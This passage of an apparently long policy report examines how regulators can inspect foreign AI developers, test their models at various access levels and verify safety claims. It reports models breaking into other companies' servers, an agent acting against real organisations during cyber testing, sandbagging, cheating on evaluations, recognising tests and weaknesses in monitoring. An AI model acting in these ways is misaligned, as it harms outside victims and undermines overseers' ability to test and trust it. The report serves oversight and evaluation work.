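| Daily penalties | No express power | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |

Daily penalties can put steady pressure on a company that refuses to cooperate. For a company with yearly sales of €20 billion, they could reach about €2.7 million a day. Article 101 mentions daily penalties in its rules for calculating penalties for models, but it does not clearly authorise them.

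During an inspection of an AI system, officials can copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company obstructs them, the national authorities must help and can call in the police. A judge can check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but cannot review whether the inspection was necessary. For now, an inspection of a chatbot would mainly concern the Act's banned practices and transparency rules, because the rules for high-risk systems do not begin to apply until December 2027.

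Officials inspecting a chatbot might find evidence about the model behind it. The Omnibus allows them to use what they find only for the purposes of the AI Act, which include enforcing its rules on models. They would still run a legal risk if they used the chatbot inspection as a pretext for investigating the model. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice annulled two inspections of the railway company Deutsche Bahn because the Commission had told its officials about a separate suspicion before an earlier inspection.

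The power of entry covers only premises "located in the Union". Officials could enter OpenAI's office in Dublin but not its headquarters in San Francisco. They may examine data stored on any medium, so they might ask an employee in Dublin to open a file on a server in California. It is unclear whether this would amount to enforcing EU law on American territory, and the company could avoid the issue by limiting which files its Dublin staff can open.

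The Commission's right to request access to the infrastructure hosting a model doesn't give it the power to inspect sites abroad. The phrase "technical means and tools" fits remote login much better than a site visit, and visiting a data centre in California would still require consent.

### Models that a developer uses but never releases

The summer's break-ins raised the question of whether the Act covers models that developers use only internally. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, notes that, according to OpenAI's own report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the attack on Hugging Face. If the Act does not cover such models, the Commission cannot demand access to this one. Andrš argues that companies cannot assume a model is exempt just because they have never released it.

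The EU AI Act may not cover models that a company uses only internally. One argument against coverage is that the Act refers to "placing on the market", and nobody in Europe receives a model that only OpenAI's staff use in San Francisco. The Act also exempts models that companies develop and use solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examines these objections and finds the research exemption especially complex. It also sets out four readings of the Act's scope that would cover models used internally.

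In its guide, Weil takes the narrower view that the Act generally does not apply to a model used only within a company, unless the model is essential for providing a product or service or affects people's rights. This exception follows a passage in the Act's introduction and the Commission's guidance. Freshfields also lists some internal use among the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market.

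Much therefore depends on how "essential" is interpreted. Andrš points out that AI companies already use AI heavily in developing new AI. If engineers could not have built a product without an unreleased model, the Commission might call that model essential to the product. The developer would reply that a model is essential to a service only if the service depends on it while running, as a bank's loan service might depend on a model that screens applications. That reading would cover hardly any research models. The exception for people's rights might apply to a model that broke into a server and copied Europeans' personal data, but the Commission would first have to establish that this had happened.

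The research exemption applies only to models that serve research alone, so it does not cover a model that also has a commercial use, such as writing everyday code for the company's products. The exemption for testing before release is a bigger obstacle for regulators in the summer's cases, because the incidents happened during tests. The Act excludes testing in real-world conditions from this exemption, but that phrase refers to planned trials, and a court might not apply it to an accidental escape.

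Some duties begin before release. The European Commission states in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. This supports the view that the Act applies during development, although a company that never meant to offer the model in Europe could deny being its provider.

The Commission may be able to avoid much of this dispute. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models with systemic risk in Europe, and Article 55 requires them to assess the risks from developing these models as well as from using them. If an unreleased model escaped from a test environment that the company also used for a model it later sold, the Commission could ask about the escape to check how the company assessed the released model's risks. The Commission should be able to get documents about the unreleased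 model this way, but probably not access to its weights. This approach would not work against a laboratory that had never offered a model in Europe.

If a court decided that the Act covers unreleased models, the Commission would have to rely mainly on fines. The fines could still be large, because the maximum depends on the company's total sales rather than its revenue from one model.

### South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States

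South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market. Foreign companies above a certain size, for example those with a million daily users in Korea, must appoint a domestic representative, and the law treats the representative's violations as the company's own. If the science ministry suspects a violation, it can demand documents and send officials into a company's offices to examine its records. These powers go further than the EU's powers over models, but they are no more useful abroad. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry announced it would impose no fines for at least the first year. A large developer has little to fear from the fine, though it may comply to stay on good terms with the Korean government.

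The United Kingdom has no law that lets a regulator demand access to a general-purpose AI model for a safety check. The government's AI Security Institute tests leading models with the developers' agreement. Under the Online Safety Act, the communications regulator Ofcom can demand information from some chatbot services, but for purposes such as protecting users from illegal content. If a developer refused to let the institute test a new model, the government could put political pressure on it but could not fine it for refusing.

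*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals before the US Congress in early December 2026, none of which had become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Because many leading developers are American, such a regulator could enter premises that the European Commission cannot, but Europeans would benefit only if the regulator shared its findings.

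### If the developer refuses and has nothing in Europe

A developer may refuse to cooperate by choice, or because a blocking law in its home country forbids it to answer. The European Commission can then impose a fine, which national courts in the EU will enforce against the company's property there. Those courts cannot seize a bank account in California. California's law on recognising foreign money judgments excludes fines and other penalties, and American courts have long declined to enforce other countries' penal laws. Chinese courts seem no more likely to enforce the fine.

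A company without an office in Europe may still have assets there, such as money that European businesses owe it for using its model. A court may be able to order those businesses to pay the Commission instead.

European privacy regulators have already faced a similar problem with Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company with no office in the EU. Between 2022 and 2024, authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands fined it about €90 million in total. Clearview called the Dutch fine unenforceable. The Dutch authority responded by looking into whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible, which might deter them from travelling to Europe.

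An unpaid fine could also make it harder for a developer to enter the European market later. The Commission has five years to enforce a fine after it becomes final, and each attempt to collect it restarts the period. If the developer opened a Paris office during that period, it would have assets there that the Commission could seize.

Regulators can also try to block the product. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek how it handled Italians' personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. People who had already installed the app could keep using it.

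The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office the powers of a product-safety authority over the AI systems it supervises. The Office can therefore require internet companies to restrict access to a chatbot's website if there is no other effective way to remove a serious risk. It has no matching power over models, because it can send requests under Article 93 only to the provider. If a developer in Hangzhou ignored a request to recall a model whose weights were already public, the Commission could not use that article to make a European website stop offering the download.

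## Testing a model from abroad: what each level of access can show

A regulator can learn a good deal about a foreign model without visiting its developer, and two government bodies regularly test foreign models remotely. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests American models, sometimes before release. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now called CAISSI, tests Chinese models that anyone can download.

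### Five levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than "black-box" access, which only lets them send a model questions and read its answers. The results can mislead, and they give little help in finding the cause of a failure. The paper calls for "white-box" access, which lets auditors examine the model's weights and internal calculations and retrain it, as well as access to documents such as training records and the developer's own test results. The table divides access to the model itself into five levels.

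| Access | What a tester can establish | What stays hidden | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use through an app or programming interface | How the public product answers, and whether its safeguards give way | What the model could do without safeguards; which version is answering | Little, since any customer can do the same |
| Use with safeguards off | Dangerous abilities that the public product blocks | Abilities that the test fails to bring out | Misuse or an accident during testing |
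| Right to retrain | Whether retraining reveals hidden abilities or removes safeguards | The model's internal calculations | Outsiders making a more dangerous version |
| Weights | How the model behaves on the tester's own computers, and what happens inside it | Filters and settings on the developer's live service | Permanent loss of control if the weights leak |
| Hosting system | Which version customers receive, with which filters and instructions | Models that run elsewhere | Exposure of customers' data and of security weaknesses |

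A higher level of access does not always include the lower ones. Someone who holds the weights can run the model but cannot see the filters on the developer's service. These filters are separate programs that block dangerous questions or answers, in addition to the refusals that the developer has trained into the model. For a test with safeguards off, the developer disables some or all of these filters and refusals.

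A tester retrains a model by supplying examples of a task with good answers, and the developer's system adjusts the weights to fit them. The developer can offer this as a remote service without handing over the weights. Retraining shows whether a safeguard would survive an attempt to remove it. In October 2026 AISI reported that leaving dangerous material out of the training data worked as a safeguard for open-weight protein models, but did not necessarily last once someone retrained the model.

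Testers have learned since 2024 that simply using a model can be enough to prove it can do something dangerous, but provides much weaker evidence that it can't. A model may fail a test because the tester stopped it too soon. AISI found that giving AI agents more computing power changed both their measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve.

A model may also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI studied this in an "auditing game" that covered ten detection methods. One team trained some models to underperform under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. Questioning the models failed when they imitated a weaker model well. Retraining worked better, because a single correct demonstration of the task restored the underperforming models' full ability. But it sometimes improved the other models too,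 so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The experiment supports Casper and colleagues' case for deeper access, though even deeper access did not make detection reliable.

Test scores can also be too high. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer can score well without having the skill being tested. Testers therefore need to obtain and read the full record of what the model did.

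### British tests of American models

AISI, which the British government set up in 2023, had studied more than 30 advanced systems within about two years. It works with OpenAI and Anthropic by voluntary agreement and has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In return, the institute helps developers find and fix weaknesses before a model is in wide use, according to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). But developers can stop cooperating at any time, and access also depends on the US government, as shown by a White House request to withhold models from Britain.

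The institute's latest major test concerned hacking. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how three OpenAI models, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off, tried to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Unlike an earlier AISI simulation, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for models to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the aim was to see whether a model could discover its own way through.

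| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost of using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

These figures come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days in mid-November, using an early version that OpenAI supplied shortly before the launch. Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence about this network, because a model with a true success rate below 78% would have less than a 5% chance of such a run.

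The result is weaker evidence about real companies. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI cautions that the results do not show performance with safeguards on. The results do support OpenAI's decision to put both Astra models in its "Critical" category for cyber capability, so a government outside the United States was able to check an important safety judgement by an American developer.

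At the median cost, the computing for all 23 successful runs would have come to less than $7,000. Building the test cost far more, because AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Both Astra models succeeded every time, so AISI can no longer use the network to measure how much better the next model is and will need a harder one. Small countries could afford to run such tests but would struggle to keep developing new ones. They might share the work, as Australia's AI safety institute agreed to do with AISI in May 2026.

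Testing without safeguards can also put outsiders at risk. In July 2026 AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models on two simulated networks. In ten of the runs, an AI agent acted on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest. The institute disclosed the incident and has since changed its security arrangements. A developer could reasonably cite the incident when a foreign regulator asks for a model with its safeguards off, although the summer's break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic show that developers have the same problem.

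### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI can test a Chinese developer's model without an agreement with the developer if the model's weights are public. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented chips, using the settings that DeepSeek recommends. CAISI (2026) first repeated one of DeepSeek's own tests and got the same result, which ruled out an obvious mistake in the setup. It then ran nine sets of questions and tasks in five fields. It had chosen its overall suite of tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

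| Test | Availability of the tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | OpenAI GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (software) | Private | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Shared with a few outsiders | 46% | 63% | 79% |

To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It gives each model a capability score and each task a difficulty score, and assumes that:

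chance of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − capability))

A computer then finds the scores that best fit all the results. On CAISI's published scale, a lead of 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 800, so on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. By DeepSeek's own figures, it matched American models only two months old. This gap is a good argument for independent testing. DeepSeek could have produced its figures without cheating, by choosing flattering tests. The model also did worse, relative to its rivals, on private tasks that could not have been in its training data. Public test questions may have leaked into that data, or the private tasks may simply have required skills that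 DeepSeek had neglected.

CAISI is not neutral. Its stated duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which gives it a reason to dwell on the weaknesses of Chinese models. But anyone with enough chips can download the same weights and check its results on the public tests.

That gives it a reason to dwell on the weaknesses of Chinese models, but anyone with enough chips can download the same weights and check its results on the public tests.

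AISI has also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It put them four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking, a smaller gap than CAISI found. The two bodies used different tasks and gave the models different amounts of computing power, so their figures don't contradict each other. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI had not tuned its tests for the open models and may have slightly underestimated them.

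Public weights made a clear difference for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and before Moonshot had published the weights. The testers could run only a few evaluations because of the "specifics" of how the model was hosted. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and it finished the attack in one of ten attempts. Its overall cyber score was based on a single set of 41 tasks, so the margin of error was larger than for other models. The testers could still establish that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

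### Is the tested model the one that people use?

Developers often produce several versions of a model, and small differences between them can matter. In April 2025 Meta entered a special version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, and it ranked second. The public version later ranked 32nd.

Two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also got different results on AISI's 32-step attack test. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the earlier version completed it in three of ten attempts and the later one in six. Ten attempts are too few to be sure that the later version was better, because two equally good models that each succeed about half the time would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the later version also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had passed,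 so it probably was better, and a regulator that had tested only the earlier version would have underestimated the later one.

A tester with the weights can record a cryptographic commitment, a short fingerprint of the file, and later ask the developer to show that its servers run the same file. A tester without the weights can send the same questions many times to the tested version and to the public service, and check whether the answers follow the same statistical pattern. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied this method to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers measurably different from those of Meta's published weights. Some providers may only have compressed the model to save money, so a mismatch is a reason to ask questions, not proof of deceit.

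The regulator should send some of these questions from ordinary customer accounts, because the developer could recognise the regulator's account and direct its questions to a better-behaved version of the model. The comparison also goes out of date with the next update, so the developer would have to report changes and keep the tested version available.

### When a model recognises a test

Car regulators have faced this problem before. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions during normal driving.

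An AI model might behave differently during a test even if nobody programmed it to. Test environments contain many clues that they are not real, such as artificial file names or a company with no customers. In April 2026 AISI described placing an AI agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, on its own research platform. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. This shows that the sandbox contained clues, but not that models change their behaviour because of them.

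Whether a model recognises that it is being tested matters less in a test of ability. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown it has the skill, even if it knew the network was simulated. Recognition matters much more in a test of how a model will choose to behave. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A model that recognises such a simulation might behave better than it would in real use, or it might attack only because it believes the attack is harmless.

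Testers can make their environments more realistic, for example by using real tasks from the developer's records with private details removed. They can also run the same task with and without obvious signs of a test and compare the results. If they have access to the model's internal calculations, they can look for a pattern that appears when the model detects a test, weaken it and see whether the behaviour changes. None of these methods guarantees that a model will fail to detect every clue, and more capable models will probably detect more of them.

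### When the developer can read the questions

A developer that hosts the model during a test can read the questions, train on them and learn which dangers worry the government. CAISI avoided this with DeepSeek V4 by running the weights on rented chips, so DeepSeek saw none of the questions. For closed models, a contract or law can forbid the developer from keeping records of the session, as the EU's new rules allow, but the tester has few ways to confirm that the developer has obeyed. The tester can limit the damage by holding back some questions and comparing a new model's scores on used and unused ones. A much higher score on the used questions would suggest that they had leaked. Secure computers that hide the questions from the developer and the weights from the tester may eventually be a better solution.

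### What test scores leave out

Testing can show a lot about what a model can do, but much less about how the developer made it. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4, for example, does not establish what data DeepSeek used, how many chips it had or how long training took. Even a tester who has the weights and can count them cannot calculate the training compute with the formula given earlier, because the file does not record how many tokens the developer trained the model on.

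Different kinds of training can also lead to the same test scores. The headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training on another model's answers, may explain Kimi K3's weakness at advanced hacking. A lack of suitable training data could produce the same scores. An inspector would need Moonshot's training records to tell which explanation is right.

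Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, poses a similar difficulty. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed hacking material from the training data, which it says lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) notes that nobody outside the company could check these figures until it published the weights. Outsiders can now check the 81%, but not the 90.5% unless Moonshot shares the earlier version, and they cannot see what material it removed. Tests can at least show how much skill remains. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the model matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks.

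A regulator can test only the models it knows about. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap between the United States and China compares publicly released models. DeepSeek or OpenAI could be using a much stronger model internally, and testing their released models would not reveal it.

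## What evidence a developer could give about its safety practices

Testing shows how a model behaves, but a regulator needs the developer's files and its employees' accounts to learn how the company behaves, for instance whether managers acted on a bad test result. Some of this evidence concerns models that outsiders cannot test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers an internal model that the company calls only "Model 2".

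Much of what developers say about safety is too vague to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly verify. A regulator would therefore first have to ask for narrower claims. For example, an inspector cannot test "we protect our weights" but can use access logs to check that "only 40 people can copy the weights, and each copy needs a second person's approval".

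### Five claims and the records behind them

| Claim | Evidence to request | How a company could stage it | What would expose the staging |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We ran these dangerous-capability tests" | Dated logs with the full record of each run and the exact model version | Test a weaker version, or keep only the reassuring runs | Computing bills for runs missing from the logs; repeats of a few tests that the inspector picks |
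| "We acted on the results" | Messages, minutes and release approvals from the weeks around the decision | Write the reasons down afterwards | Edit histories; the accounts of people who argued against the decision |
| "Our weights are secure" | Access logs, a list of everyone who can copy the weights, reports of attempted break-ins | Tighten permissions before the visit, or leave some servers out | Logs from several months earlier; an unannounced break-in attempt by the inspector's experts |
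| "We report incidents" | All incident files, including minor and closed cases, and the method used to find them | Label serious cases as minor, or search where little will turn up | Victims' records; fake incidents planted to test the search |
| "Staff can object" | Past objections and what became of the people who made them; separate interviews; a channel for whistleblowers | Choose and coach the interviewees | Random selection of interviewees; conversations with former employees |

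One log is easy to fake, but it is much harder to make the fake agree with the computing bill, the engineers' calendars and their chat messages from the same week. Even genuine logs prove only that the tests took place, and tests can miss problems. In March, METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced AI models, examined Anthropic's case for the safety of Claude Opus 4.6. It found minor misbehaviour that the company's tests had not caught, and warned that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results.

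Decision records matter because a company can find a problem, publish it and still suffer the consequences. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's break-ins to poor operational security and two traits of the company's models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both traits in documents published with earlier models. An inspector should ask who read those findings at the time, what they proposed, and why it wasn't enough. Some claims about action are easier to check. To improve safety, Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported slowing down reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Records of chip use could confirm the slowdown.

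The best evidence about a developer's security comes from a serious attempt to defeat it. Early in 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. METR also found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). These exercises show that outsiders can find holes that a company's own staff have missed. They don't show that a thief could have taken the model weights, which have other protections.

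A developer may reply that inspectors are themselves a security risk. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models, and later tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but treated both incidents as near misses. A foreign regulator that held descriptions of several developers' defences would be a more attractive target than METR. The regulator would do better to read such documents on each developer's premises and leave them there.

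### How an outside request turned up a fourth incident

A company may struggle to compile a complete list of its incidents even when it wants to. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model did in each run, and found three break-ins. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

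Finding the four incidents again is only modest evidence that the search works. A search that misses a third of all incidents would still find all four about one time in five, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. Reading transcripts at random could also leave many incidents undetected. An inspector who read 3,000 and found nothing could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 contained an incident, but one in 1,000 would still be 481,000 transcripts. An inspector would learn more by planting 100 realistic fake incidents and counting how many the search finds.

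The inspector can also compare the company's files with those of outside parties. For example, AISI disclosed the tests in which Mythos 5 acted on the live internet, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs. A developer whose incident file omitted a case like this would need to explain the omission.

### Interviewing staff

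Interviews can reveal information that nobody wrote down, provided the inspector chooses whom to interview. Suppose managers overruled a safety objection, and 30 of the company's 600 employees know about it. An inspector who interviews 40 employees at random has about an 88% chance of interviewing at least one of the 30. If half of the 30 would keep quiet, the chance of hearing about the objection falls to about 65%. If the company picks the 40 employees, the chance may be close to zero.

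The inspector should interview employees one at a time, without managers or company lawyers present, and should speak to enough of them that the company cannot work out who said what. Former employees have less to fear, although some may have signed confidentiality agreements or hold shares in the company. In September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction. A resignation like this shows a serious disagreement, but an inspector would still need to find out what happens to people who object and stay.

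### What METR concluded from Anthropic's risk report

The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a 186-page report from Anthropic that covers February to July 2026. In the report, the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous material. Anthropic argues that its models probably cannot do much in secret, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably limit the harm.

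METR published its assessment of that argument in October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or black out any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes in response to the company's comments and kept its conclusions.

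The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave well. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the internal version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

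A reader can accept the rating and still reject much of the argument for it. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe whatever its aims, but that reassurance lasts only until a stronger model arrives. After that, much depends on how well the company's assessment distinguishes safe models from dangerous ones. As a hypothetical example, if a model has a 10% chance of being severely misaligned, and the assessment passes 95% of safe models and 60% of misaligned ones, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment only to about 6.6%. If the assessment passes just 5% of misaligned models, a pass lowers the chance to about 0.6%. METR's doubts suggest that Anthropic has not shown which of these cases is closer to its own.

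The public version was misleading about monitoring, even though an expert who read the internal version agreed with the overall rating. A foreign regulator should therefore ask for the internal version. METR's review shows that this version exists and contains examples that matter, so the European Commission could request it by name under Article 91 of the AI Act.

A document alone may not be enough. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also supplied internal documents and written answers, and let the reviewers interview key employees. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and showed METR five passages that it withheld from the public. Even then, METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for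 weeks without a major incident, and that kind of evidence is unavailable for a model the developer has not released.

### More access, and more redactions

METR saw far more in the autumn, when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In August the company had told the public that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private report gave a central estimate just below two, and described it as more likely too high than too low, but also described a factor above two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public wording was defensible, but it gave readers little idea of how close the estimate was to two.

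After seeing the private report and other internal data, METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

The public cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's view of the speed-up. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's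 interpretation of it, and METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A foreign regulator is in the same position unless it can get the evidence itself.

### What California makes developers disclose

Regulators elsewhere can compare a developer's account with disclosures required by California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to describe their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using models internally, and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the idea behind the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices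 and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims.

Checking these disclosures would mean comparing the published framework with the test logs and decision records described above. The law lets a company black out trade secrets and security details, but the company must describe and justify the redactions where it can, and keep the full text for five years. A regulator with the right powers could therefore read the hidden text later and judge whether the company's reasons were honest. A foreign regulator could also ask the developer for the reports it sent to California and compare them with what it had told Europe.

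SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. The law's strictest duties apply only to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million, so for them the penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue. A company would probably worry more about the damage to its reputation.

The incident reports have a large gap because the law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The definition also covers some cases of deception and catastrophic harm, but a model breaking into another company's servers might not count if nobody was hurt. Singer and colleagues conclude that California still needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and to strengthen its system of outside evaluation.

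SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks if they report a serious danger to California's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law does not mention foreign regulators, so an engineer in San Francisco who used the EU AI Office's online whistleblower channel could not count on SB 53 for protection.

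### Evaluators with desks and badges

An embedded evaluator is an outside expert with employee-like access to a developer's models, systems, staff and documents over a long period. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to bring in a team of such evaluators and give them desks, badges and access to the company's training and safety procedures. According to Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, the evaluators would be free to publish key findings on risks and incidents, and on "the access they received or didn't receive". Within hours, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company develops Grok, supported the plan, and Altman said he would welcome evaluators at OpenAI. Ough notes that such promises don't always last, citing the "Superalignment" unit that OpenAI announced in 2023 and dissolved within a year.

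Six days after Amodei's offer, the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, published its conditions in an open letter signed by the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, among others. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the forum demands that evaluators have the same access to systems, data and workspaces as the company's own risk assessors. Evaluators should also be able to speak directly to the board and publish their results without fear of retaliation. The forum also wants each company to admit several evaluators with different specialities.

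Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), the team's six members have company hardware, a workspace and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can no longer veto publication of the team's conclusions. But it can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). These terms largely meet the letter's demands on access but only partly meet its demands on publication.

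Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Google, Meta and OpenAI have some experience of this kind of scrutiny too. They joined Anthropic in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed risks from AI agents that the companies use internally.

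It is much less clear whether a foreign official could get a badge. The organisations Anthropic named are all private. Foreign companies are evidently eligible, since Accenture has its headquarters in Dublin, but that doesn't help an official from Brussels who wants to exercise public powers. An evaluator's nationality could also be an obstacle. American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen in San Francisco as an export to that person's country, and it would be even harder to admit someone from a rival state.

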